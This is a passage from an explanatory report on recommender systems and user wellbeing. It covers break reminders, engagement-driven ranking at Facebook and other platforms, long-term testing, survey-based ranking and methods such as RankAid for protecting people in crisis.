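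The researchers explain this as "forced exploration". They say the campaign showed celebrity videos to people who would otherwise have seen few of them, and that when people watched, the recommender raised its estimate of their interest and kept showing them similar videos after the campaign ended.

Several results fit this explanation. Games, anime, sports and celebrity videos took up a larger share of the treatment group's recommendations during the campaign and for weeks afterwards, while books and cars took up less. A category generally gained more if fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing a lot of it. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the video ranking doesn't control, or on people who never opened the app during those hours.

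The reminders' effect did not fade when the campaign ended, which suggests they were more than a novelty. They are also unlikely to have worked as advertisements for celebrities, because people became more willing to watch almost everything, not celebrity-related videos in particular. The researchers accept that the campaign could have strengthened people's attachment to the platform in general.

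Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase in use. Why use increased is less certain, because the researchers used the recommender's output to infer what it had learned. The share of celebrity videos among recommendations rose only from about 2.03 to 2.06 per cent. People who stay up later may also watch different kinds of videos, which could change the mix even if the recommender had not learned about a previously hidden taste.

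The researchers call the effect on welfare "an open question" because they measured only what people did on the app. Some users may have enjoyed a better-matched feed, and others may have lost sleep they needed. The campaign still seems to have failed at its stated aim, because users who are watching videos at 3 am are not sleeping. A platform could reduce the risk by showing reminders outside the feed and excluding responses to them from the recommender's training data.

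### Suggesting breaks to increase engagement

A company might also suggest breaks because it expects them to bring people back more often, and *Learning to Suggest Breaks* works out when this would pay. In its model, the system answers a share p of each user's requests for content by suggesting a break. In the long run, the user's rate of requests settles at:

request rate = (γ ÷ δ) × q × (1 − q × α ÷ β), where q = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

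Here α is how quickly the habit of visiting fades, β is how strongly recommendations draw the user back, γ is how quickly interest recovers, and δ is how quickly use exhausts it. Requests are highest when the share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative.

The table shows a user for whom γ/δ is 10 requests a day and α/β is 0.25.

| Share of requests answered with a break | Requests per day | Items shown per day |
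|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 1.7 |

The system would choose 50 per cent, because it maximises requests. The user would come back more often but see fewer items. That might be a pleasant habit of short visits, or it might mean checking the phone all day. The model can't distinguish between these two cases because it has no separate measure of wellbeing. It assumes that sustained engagement and wellbeing go together.

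The system suggests breaks only to people whose engagement will rise if they take them. If recommendations draw someone back only weakly, so that α/β is above 0.5, the share of breaks that maximises engagement is zero. A student scrolling the night before an exam might badly need a break, but the system would never suggest one if it reduced long-term use.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users based on a million film ratings. It raised long-term engagement by 5.98 per cent compared with never suggesting breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.74 per cent, although the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. A slightly lower threshold reduced engagement. The simulated users behaved much as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond to either approach.

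### The dispute over personal data

The argument for tailoring is that people need different things from a prompt. A message set to appear after 60 minutes interrupts both a girl chatting with her cousin and a girl who has spent the hour on posts about self-harm. If it usually arrives at the wrong moment, both may learn to dismiss it without reading it. A system that detected the second girl's repeated viewing could prompt her earlier and not interrupt the first.

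The argument against tailored nudges is that a platform can use the same knowledge to keep users watching. If it learns that a man trying to give up gambling usually relapses late on payday, it could suggest that he put his phone away that evening, or it could show him a betting advertisement. Both require the same prediction, and the advertisement brings in money.

Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok identified a "habit moment", when a new user has watched 260 videos within a week, ABC News reports. Watching that many can take under 35 minutes. A company could use that figure to decide when to suggest an early break, but TikTok allegedly used it in internal presentations about keeping more users.

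Defenders of tailoring can reply that platforms already have this information, so refusing to use it to protect users would leave only the harmful uses. This argument is persuasive for simple facts such as how long someone has been watching, but much weaker if the nudge requires the company to infer a diagnosis or collect more data. A company can use a real benefit to users as a pretext for collecting more data than that benefit requires. 5Rights Foundation found that Instagram encouraged its teenage accounts to link their Facebook accounts and to add their full names, saying that full names would help friends recognise them.

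The poor results of generic prompts don't prove that effective prompts need personal data. TikTok's prompt barely reduced use, but the company allegedly approved it on the condition that its effect would be small. A generic prompt that is harder to dismiss might do better. Tailoring doesn't reliably help either, as the trial of age-tailored crisis pages showed.

A reasonable compromise would be to base prompts on the current session, such as the time of night or a long run of similar posts, and to let users change what triggers them. The platform should delete its record of the session afterwards and never use it for ranking or advertising. This would miss some people whose difficulties show up only over months. Before a platform uses more intimate data to reach them, it should have to show that doing so makes the prompts more helpful.

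### What would a fair trial measure?

A fair trial would randomly assign people to no prompt, a generic prompt, or a tailored prompt. Without the generic prompt group, researchers could show that a tailored prompt works but not that it needs personal data. They should compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the prompt, because those who respond may already want to stop.

Fairplay suggests asking companies how many people close the app after a reminder, how long they stay away and how many snooze the reminder. These figures would show if a reminder has no effect, but they still only measure behaviour. Fairplay also recommends asking teenagers whether their time on the app is good or bad for them, which is closer to measuring wellbeing.

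For a break reminder, the main outcomes should be sleep, mood and whether people feel they spent their time as they wanted. Researchers should ask about these on a later day, when the person isn't trying to get back to a video. They should also measure use of other apps, since people who quit Facebook spent much of the saved time elsewhere. For a prompt to change topic, they should also measure how much distressing material the person sees over the following weeks.

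Such a trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.02 standard deviations, about a third of the average gain from quitting Facebook. The sleep-reminder study analysed 100,000 in each, so a big platform could run a trial this size. Researchers should report results separately for people who were already distressed, and record serious harms even if they are too rare to compare statistically.

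The trial should also continue for at least two months after the prompts stop, in case the recommender has learned something from them. The researchers should decide beforehand how much improvement in sleep or mood would justify keeping the prompts, so that the company can't declare success based on taps or press coverage.

Someone other than the company should check the results. AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* describes a plan for an independent auditor and the settling states to regularly assess whether Meta's required safety features are in place and working. Those checks will be more useful if "working" means that a prompt helped the person who saw it, rather than only that it appeared on the screen.

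## What do platforms give up when they rank for more than engagement?

Platforms that rank for more than engagement often lose a little usage at first. In several documented cases usage later recovered, but companies usually judge a change within about two weeks, so they may miss the recovery. Facebook weakened one safety change because people opened the app less often. But its users were just as active after it stopped ranking posts higher for attracting angry reactions.

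Platforms give up far more when they abandon engagement prediction altogether. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven major platforms, reports that in the 2020 election experiments, largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Most arguments inside companies are about smaller changes that keep engagement in the formula and add other signals.

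Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels at which a company sets goals. The ranking formula weighs predictions about each post. A launch decision usually depends on a test lasting one or two weeks. A team's goal covers six to twelve months, and the company measures progress against a holdout group of users who don't receive the team's changes. The highest level consists of company-wide figures such as revenue and daily users. A safety measure can carry a large weight in the formula, but managers may still reject it at the launch decision if they look mainly at daily users.

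### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He said passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

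Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved knew each other. Before those adjustments, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, and a political post with ten long, angry comments would earn 300. Facebook also surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, KEYT reports. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

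In tests that August, Facebook gave up some time spent, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The benefit to users was less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal documents in which the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. Facebook's surveys that summer also found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had fallen.

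Publishers and political parties adapted to the metric. The chief executive of BuzzFeed told Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the change. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party had chosen what to post, so both had reasons to blame Facebook. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion when they found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

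A Facebook team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares as they travelled down long chains of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the team asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but a memo recorded a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI, its measure of "meaningful social interactions", partly for users' wellbeing, but was now using it to protect engagement from a safety change.

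### The angry reaction and the "bad for the world" test

Facebook later corrected part of its formula, apparently without losing user activity. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes from 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to lower their weight worldwide. In 2020 it cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

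Facebook may have given up nothing by making this change, because people rarely used the angry reaction. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. At one and a half points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 1 per cent as many points as likes. Angry reactions clustered on harmful posts, so Facebook could push those posts down while leaving most of the feed almost unchanged. Platforms would probably give up more by dropping a signal that affects every post, such as watch time.

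Facebook faced a clearer trade-off after it asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached a large audience. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and ranked those posts lower. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary.

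The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changed the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. Other considerations may well have mattered, but the summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying a different approach, so users got weaker protection because of an engagement metric. Roose and colleagues do not report how large the fall was or how long the test ran, so sessions might have recovered if Facebook had waited.

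### Why a two-week test and a one-year test can disagree

In one experiment, Facebook began sending some users only the notifications it considered relevant. They spent less time on the platform at first, but after a year they were spending more time than the control group, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a paper based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

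YouTube had a similar result when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook did the opposite, removing several quality measures, including those against clickbait, from some users' ranking. After a month those users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

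Such reversals can happen because a change has both fast and slow effects. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results, people had to search more to complete the same task, so their frustration could have looked like engagement in a short test. They gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. When a platform sends fewer notifications, the loss is immediate because each alert it doesn't send can mean one fewer visit. The benefit probably takes longer, as people learn that the remaining alerts are worth opening.

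Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If a gradual effect follows this pattern, its size after t days is:

gradual effect = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

Suppose a change immediately cuts visits by 1 per cent and gradually adds 1.5 per cent as people come to trust the service more.

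| Days since the change | Immediate effect | Gradual effect | Net effect on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1.00% | +0.41% | −0.59% |
| 30 | −1.00% | +0.75% | −0.25% |
| 90 | −1.00% | +1.31% | +0.31% |
| 365 | −1.00% | +1.50% | +0.50% |

A company that decided after two weeks would reject this change, although it would break even after about seven weeks.

Other effects fade. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft application that showed users a special page about an update. Page views dropped significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third week. Short tests also include too many heavy users, because people who open an app once a month may not appear in them.

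Most short tests still correctly show whether a change helps or hurts. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. This is less reassuring for safety changes, because the workshop identified content quality as one of the few areas where early results reverse more often. Two months is also too short to detect a reversal that takes a year. Companies tend to stop tests that start badly, so they may never see whether the results would have recovered.

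A better choice of metric can sometimes avoid the conflict. Instagram used to send the notifications people were most likely to click, even to people who would have opened the app anyway. It then began to estimate how much difference each notification made. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

These results all measure usage. They show that a company may be able to make a change without serious harm to its business, but people who spend more time on Facebook after a year aren't necessarily better off.

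### Ranking by surveys, quality and stated preferences

To rank by satisfaction, a platform asks a random sample of users about particular posts. It trains a model to predict their answers, then estimates how every user would answer about every candidate post. The prediction becomes another term in the ranking formula:

score = engagement terms + w × predicted survey answer

The weight w determines how much engagement the platform will give up for a better predicted answer. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. Such predictions are too weak to judge one person's reaction to one post, but they can still improve a feed on average. When Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to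 its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in a 15-day test.

Companies have since reported further gains. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey-trained model that increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Users rate how closely a video fits their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta claims that the match between its recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3 per cent to more than 70 per cent, Social Media Today reports. *SaFRO* (2026) compared search results ranked for satisfaction with results ranked for engagement on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Retention was higher among users who saw the results ranked for satisfaction, and the gap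 kept growing over 60 days.

These results suggest that ranking for satisfaction can be good for business, but some of the tests barely measure satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) uses a model meant to capture whether people are satisfied after a video, but reports a 7 per cent rise in viewing time as evidence of its success. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) counts watch time, likes and comments among its "user satisfaction metrics". A system could improve all of these by making videos harder to stop watching. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) provides better evidence because its questionnaire scores improved too, although its test lasted only a week.

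A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Paid raters label a sample of posts for qualities such as accuracy or toxicity, and a model learns to score the rest. Quality scores can therefore lower the ranking of clickbait that people can't resist. Many workshop participants had found that higher-quality posts tended to have lower predicted engagement, so a platform has to give quality its own weight. But somebody has to decide what counts as quality, and a single score can't account for posts that help some people and harm others.

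Users can also state their preferences through settings and buttons, but so few do that defaults matter far more. An internal Meta document found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Rare signals can still be useful, as when Facebook trained a model on feedback such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

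Platforms may also infer a preference from clicks and describe it as something the user wants. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists a prediction of how likely it is "that you want to receive this notification". One input to this prediction is how many notifications of that type the user has clicked.

### Limiting the harm a change may do

A platform can also keep ranking for engagement but set a guardrail on safety. *NEXT* (2026) reports a test with such guardrails on a video platform with about 100 million users. The new recommender raised watch time by 0.53 per cent, with no statistically significant worsening in safety or negative feedback.

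Requiring only that a test show no statistically significant worsening is a weak standard, because a noisy test can miss real harm. Suppose a company allows reports of distressing posts to rise by at most 1 per cent. A test estimates a rise of 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.6 to 2.2. This estimate isn't statistically significant, but the true rise could be more than twice the limit. The company should require the whole interval to be below 1 per cent.

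Small losses also accumulate. If 20 changes each increase such reports by 0.5 per cent, the total increase is about 10 per cent, although every change passed. To detect this, a company has to compare its current product with one that has none of the 20 changes.

### The "Better Feeds" proposals

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms measure the long-term effects of their design changes. Each year, a platform would freeze the design for a representative holdout group for at least 12 months, except for changes that directly prevent serious harm. It would compare the group's retention, reported experiences and measures of harm with those of other users, and publish the results, which an independent auditor would check.

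The group also wants platforms to disclose the data and weights in their ranking formulas, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they evaluate the teams that design recommenders. Those evaluations are important because pay and promotion may depend on them. Users would be able to choose a feed designed for their long-term value, and minors would get one by default. A platform that didn't know what served minors in the long term would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

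Raw weights can mislead because they depend on units. A weight of 6 per minute of predicted viewing has the same effect as 0.1 per second, although it looks 60 times as large. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If predicted viewing has a standard deviation of half a minute, or 30 seconds, both versions give 3. Platforms would then publish only which quarter of the range each weight falls in, to protect trade secrets.

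One reasonable objection to long experiments is that they take engineering work and withhold improvements from some users, as Sigerson and colleagues note. Large companies can still run them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a nine-year experiment in which some Facebook users saw no advertisements in their feeds. Smaller platforms would find it harder, because they need to withhold improvements from a larger share of their users to get a precise result.

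Companies could also game the rules by neglecting the holdout group's feed to make the current product look better, or by publishing one set of team metrics and using another. Audits should make both harder. Facebook has often defended keeping its formula secret by arguing that disclosure would help people manipulate the feed. Publishing broad ranges would help manipulators less than X's exact weights do.

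Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Random sampling helps only if enough of the people sampled respond. Instead of sending everyone more questions, a platform could follow up more persistently with a small sample. It could also report response rates separately for groups at higher risk.

Even a perfectly run holdout would have missed much of what went wrong with MSI. When publishers and parties wrote angrier posts to suit the new ranking, users in the holdout group could see those posts too. A holdout also shows only whether a feed is better or worse than last year's. If both versions harm some users equally, the experiment will show no difference. So platforms would also need to test substantially different designs, ideally on whole countries or communities, so that the people who write posts adapt as well.

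### What makes one proxy safer than another?

Every replacement for engagement is also a proxy. Facebook used "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) as a proxy for good relationships, and platforms use survey answers as a proxy for satisfaction. Even retention over 60 days can fail as a measure once a team optimises an early sign of it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts who will stay.

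A proxy is safer if it is hard to fake. Facebook once counted a comment containing only a full stop as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. A publisher would find it much harder to influence a survey of randomly chosen users.

It also helps to judge a ranking by something it doesn't optimise. If a platform trains its feed on whether people say posts match their interests, it should check the result with different questions, such as whether they regret the time they spent or saw something that distressed them. Otherwise the system may learn to raise scores on the first question without improving anything else.

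The measure should also track the harm closely enough to show when it changes. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but did not detectably affect general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A platform that wants to protect teenagers from unwanted messages should therefore count how many teenagers receive them, and use wellbeing as a wider check for side effects.

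A more personal proxy can be more dangerous for people at risk. Someone with an eating disorder might truthfully say in a survey that a dieting video matches her interests perfectly, and a feed trained on survey answers would then show her more. Limiting how much of this material any user receives would protect her better, provided the platform checks exposure among the users who see the most rather than relying on the average.

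## Can a recommender protect people in crisis without knowing who they are?

A recommender can protect people in crisis without identifying them if it limits harmful posts for everyone. To treat people in crisis differently, it has to identify them, and software that does this makes many mistakes. If 1 user in 100 is in crisis, even a fairly good detector will flag three people who are not in crisis for every one who is.

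### How RankAid adjusts a feed

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose RankAid, a re-ranking formula for people who may be suicidal. An ordinary recommender first predicts how likely the user is to choose each item, which gives the item's relevance. RankAid then adjusts the scores:

score = max(0, relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value)

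Vulnerability runs from 0 for a stable user to 1 for one in extreme crisis. Risk is an item's potential to harm, and therapeutic value is its potential to calm or comfort, both also scored from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the reward, and "max" stops the score from falling below zero. When vulnerability is 0, neither adjustment applies and the feed is unchanged.

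Suppose α and β are both 0.2, as in the study. A bleak film has relevance 0.9, risk 0.8 and therapeutic value 0.1. A gentle comedy has relevance 0.7, risk 0.1 and therapeutic value 0.8.

| Vulnerability | Score of the bleak film | Score of the comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The comedy moves ahead once vulnerability passes about 0.71.

With these weights, RankAid can close a relevance gap of at most 0.4, by taking 0.2 off the riskiest item and adding 0.2 to the most therapeutic one. If someone has lingered on self-harm posts for weeks, those posts may have a predicted relevance of 0.95, and everything else 0.5. The harmful posts would then stay on top even at maximum vulnerability. Larger weights would solve this, but the platform would have to choose them with such users in mind.

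The researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of a million film ratings. They instructed a language model, Qwen 3.5, to act as a psychologist and score each film from its title, genres and synopsis. It labelled 18 per cent of the films harmful and 48 per cent therapeutic. For example, it gave the thriller *Copycat* a risk score of 0.7 and *Toy Story* a score of 0.05. The researchers then raised every user's vulnerability from 0 to 1 and recorded the top ten recommendations.

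They measured accuracy with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when the films a user rated highly appear nearer the top of the list. If the user liked only one film, the list scores 1 with that film first, 0.63 with it second and 0.5 with it third.

| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
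| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but NDCG fell by about a third. That loss could be justified if it kept someone safe, but much of it seems to add little safety. Harmful films initially filled only about 9 of every 100 places, while neutral films filled about 38. The harmful films were already gone by the time vulnerability reached 0.56, and at maximum vulnerability neutral films filled about 3 places. RankAid therefore mostly replaced neutral films with therapeutic ones.

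No real person in crisis took part in the simulation. The ratings came from ordinary film fans, so the accuracy figures don't show what a suicidal person would want to watch. The same language model supplied the scores that RankAid used and the labels the researchers used to judge the result. The simulation shows that the formula moves films in the intended direction, but not that a feed of light comedies would help anyone through a crisis. It also leaves out the hardest step, estimating each user's vulnerability, which the researchers assume other software has already done.

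### Re-ranking, screening and guaranteed limits

A platform can also re-rank a feed without any information about the user. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, had a language model compare the items in a list two at a time. For each pair, the model picked the more harmful item or labelled both harmless. Each pick gave an item one point, and the items with the most points went to the bottom of the list.

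The researchers tested this on lists of 20 YouTube videos. When half the videos were harmful, the best version of the method produced rankings in which 86.1 per cent of the first five videos were harmless, compared with 78.7 per cent for a ranking based on OpenAI's moderation tool. The improvement over the original order is harder to judge, because the paper reports that 74.8 per cent of the first five were harmless before re-ranking, although a random order would give about 50 per cent. The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a current model would probably do better.

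Comparing pairs takes a lot of computation, because 20 items form 190 pairs and the model has to consider them all each time the feed refreshes. RankAid avoids this by having the model label each item once, in advance. Oak and colleagues also move harmful items down instead of removing them, to preserve free expression and a range of views. This protects someone who looks at only the first few posts, but someone who scrolls through all 20 still sees every harmful one. Moving items down would therefore do little to interrupt the "binge periods" that the coroner described after Molly Russell's death.

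Individual screening uses far more information about the viewer. Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan (2026) argue in *SafeScreen* that a video's safety depends on the viewer as well as the content. A video about hospitals might comfort a former nurse who has dementia but distress a child recovering from surgery. SafeScreen starts with a profile of the person's triggers, interests and cognitive level, and retrieves three to five candidate videos. A language model writes questions about the videos, such as whether they contain sudden loud noises, and a second model answers them by analysing the first five minutes of each video. The system rejects a video as soon as it finds a problem and shows the first one that passes.

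Zhao and colleagues tested SafeScreen with 90 requests from 30 invented dementia patients. It departed from YouTube's ranking in 80 to 93 per cent of cases, but this is weak evidence of safety. If departing means choosing something other than YouTube's top result, picking at random from five videos would do so 80 per cent of the time. The method suits a care home, where staff can write the profile and approve sensitive requests, but a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts has nobody to write a profile for them.

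De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, offer a filter with a mathematical guarantee. Someone sets a limit on the share of unwanted items, meaning those that users flag with buttons such as "do not recommend". The filter drops items that score below a threshold, and the platform chooses the threshold by checking past data on n users:

(n × average unwanted share in the past data + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

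The added 1 provides a margin for small samples. To meet a 2 per cent limit, the share of unwanted items in the past data can be at most about 1 per cent with 99 users, or 1.9 per cent with 999. If future users resemble past ones, the average share of unwanted items will stay within the limit, whatever recommender the platform uses.

A strict limit can remove so many items that the feed runs short. The researchers filled the gaps with videos the user had already seen and not flagged. On data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, this preserved more accuracy than removal alone. The feed stayed within the limit only if the reused videos were ones the person had spent time watching, because people sometimes flagged a video they had skipped the first time.

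The guarantee has serious gaps for people in crisis. It applies to the average across users, so a 1 per cent limit would allow 10 people in every 1,000 to receive nothing but unwanted items, as long as the other 990 received none. It also depends on people flagging what they don't want. Even among Kuaishou users who had flagged something, more than 95 per cent flagged at most 1 video in 100. Someone who lingers on self-harm videos and never flags them would get no protection. The filter might use those videos as safe replacements because the person had watched them. To close these gaps, a platform could apply the limit to posts that independent reviewers judge harmful, and check that it holds for the users who see the most of those posts.

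### Why a penalty can fail when tastes change

RankAid and the Kuaishou filter both treat people's tastes as fixed, but recommendations can change what people like. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that this can defeat a penalty on harm. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users who reject its recommendations may find such items elsewhere. The platform tries to maximise:

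chance of a click − λ × chance of harm

Here λ is the size of the penalty. A user can come to harm only by rejecting the recommendations, so:

chance of harm = (1 − chance of a click) × harmful share of what the user would choose elsewhere

If tastes never change, the harmful share is constant, and more clicks always mean less harm. The ranking with the most clicks is therefore best however large λ is, so the penalty has no effect.

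The result is very different if people's tastes move towards what they watch. In the invented example below, a platform can recommend strict dieting videos or cooking videos to a user who might otherwise look for posts that promote eating disorders. For simplicity, the chance of a click stays the same.

| | Strict dieting videos | Cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 60% | 55% |
| Harmful share elsewhere, at first | 20% | 20% |
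| Chance of harm, at first | 8% | 9% |
| Harmful share elsewhere, once tastes change | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of harm, once tastes change | 16% | 4.5% |

A platform that ignores changes in users' tastes will choose the dieting videos because they seem better for both clicks and safety. But in the long run, they lead to more than three times as much harm as the cooking videos.

Chee and colleagues prove that a system which alternates between updating its estimate of a user's tastes and choosing new recommendations can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so λ still has no effect. Their own method calculates how recommendations will change tastes over the long run. In simulations based on real film ratings, it cut the chance that a user would choose a harmful science-fiction film from 5.4 to 3.7 per cent and raised the chance of a click from 75 to 81 per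 cent, compared with a policy that assumed fixed tastes. For fantasy films, it was no safer than the alternating system.

These numbers don't estimate the harm real platforms cause, because the researchers counted a film as harmful if a parental guide rated it "severe" for something like violence or nudity, and they assumed how quickly tastes change. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite the work as showing that fixed penalties can even increase long-term harm. More precisely, the penalty in the model has no effect, and the click-maximising ranking causes the harm. RankAid's penalty would still push down harmful items in the feed, since the proof concerns items that the platform never recommends. But RankAid doesn't account for how the remaining items might change what the person wants next.

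### Most people flagged would not be in crisis

RankAid needs an estimate of each user's vulnerability. Suppose a platform's software performs about as well as Koko's crisis classifier did in tests. It detects 64 per cent of people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). If 1 user in 100 is in crisis, the results for 10,000 users are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
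|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Not in crisis | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Everyone | 262 | 9,738 | 10,000 |

Only 64 of the 262 people flagged (about 24 per cent) are in crisis. The software rarely flags someone who isn't, but such people outnumber those in crisis by 99 to 1.

The share of flagged users who are actually in crisis depends heavily on whom the platform checks. If 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis, only 3 per cent of flagged users are in crisis. If the platform checks only people who have searched for suicide-related terms, and 1 in 5 of them is in crisis, the figure rises to 89 per cent. Software that works well in a crisis service can therefore perform badly on a general video app.

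Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the platform checked everyone once a week and its errors were independent, about 65 per cent of people who were never in crisis would receive at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the software would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as someone who writes dark poetry, so fewer people would receive a false flag but some would receive many.

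A platform could allow for its uncertainty by giving RankAid the average vulnerability of the people it flags. If people in crisis count as 1 and everyone else as 0, that average is 0.24. In the two-film example, the bleak film would stay on top, because the order doesn't change until vulnerability reaches 0.71. Tripling both weights to 0.6 would be just enough to reverse the order at 0.24, but it would also change the feeds of the 198 flagged people who aren't in crisis. The 36 people in crisis whom the software missed would see no change with either set of weights.

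### Protecting everyone or only those who seem at risk

Targeting spares most people a restriction they don't need. Few thriller fans would want a platform to hide *Copycat* from them to protect someone else. Targeting also allows stronger measures, since a feed that is 97 per cent comforting films might suit someone for a bad week but would be tiresome for a year.

The main objection to estimating users' vulnerability is privacy, because a platform has to look for signs of mental illness in what people write, search for and watch. This monitoring is intrusive and may still give the wrong answer, since the same pattern of use can accompany rising wellbeing in one person and falling wellbeing in another, as Docherty and Biega point out. A company that stores vulnerability scores could also use them to sell advertising, or lose them in a data breach.

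The changed feed could reveal the score. If a person's recommendations suddenly fill with gentle comedies, they may realise why, and so may anyone who sees their screen. If people learn that expressing despair changes what they see, some may stop writing about it, even to friends who could have helped.

Protecting everyone avoids these problems and covers the people a detector would miss. The main drawback is lost peer support. Instagram allows people to post about their own struggles with suicide and self-harm but hides those posts from teenagers, even if the teenager follows the person who posted them, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Instagram needs only a user's age to apply this rule. The rule may keep a vulnerable 15-year-old from seeing a distressing post, but it also stops her from reading a friend's account of recovery.

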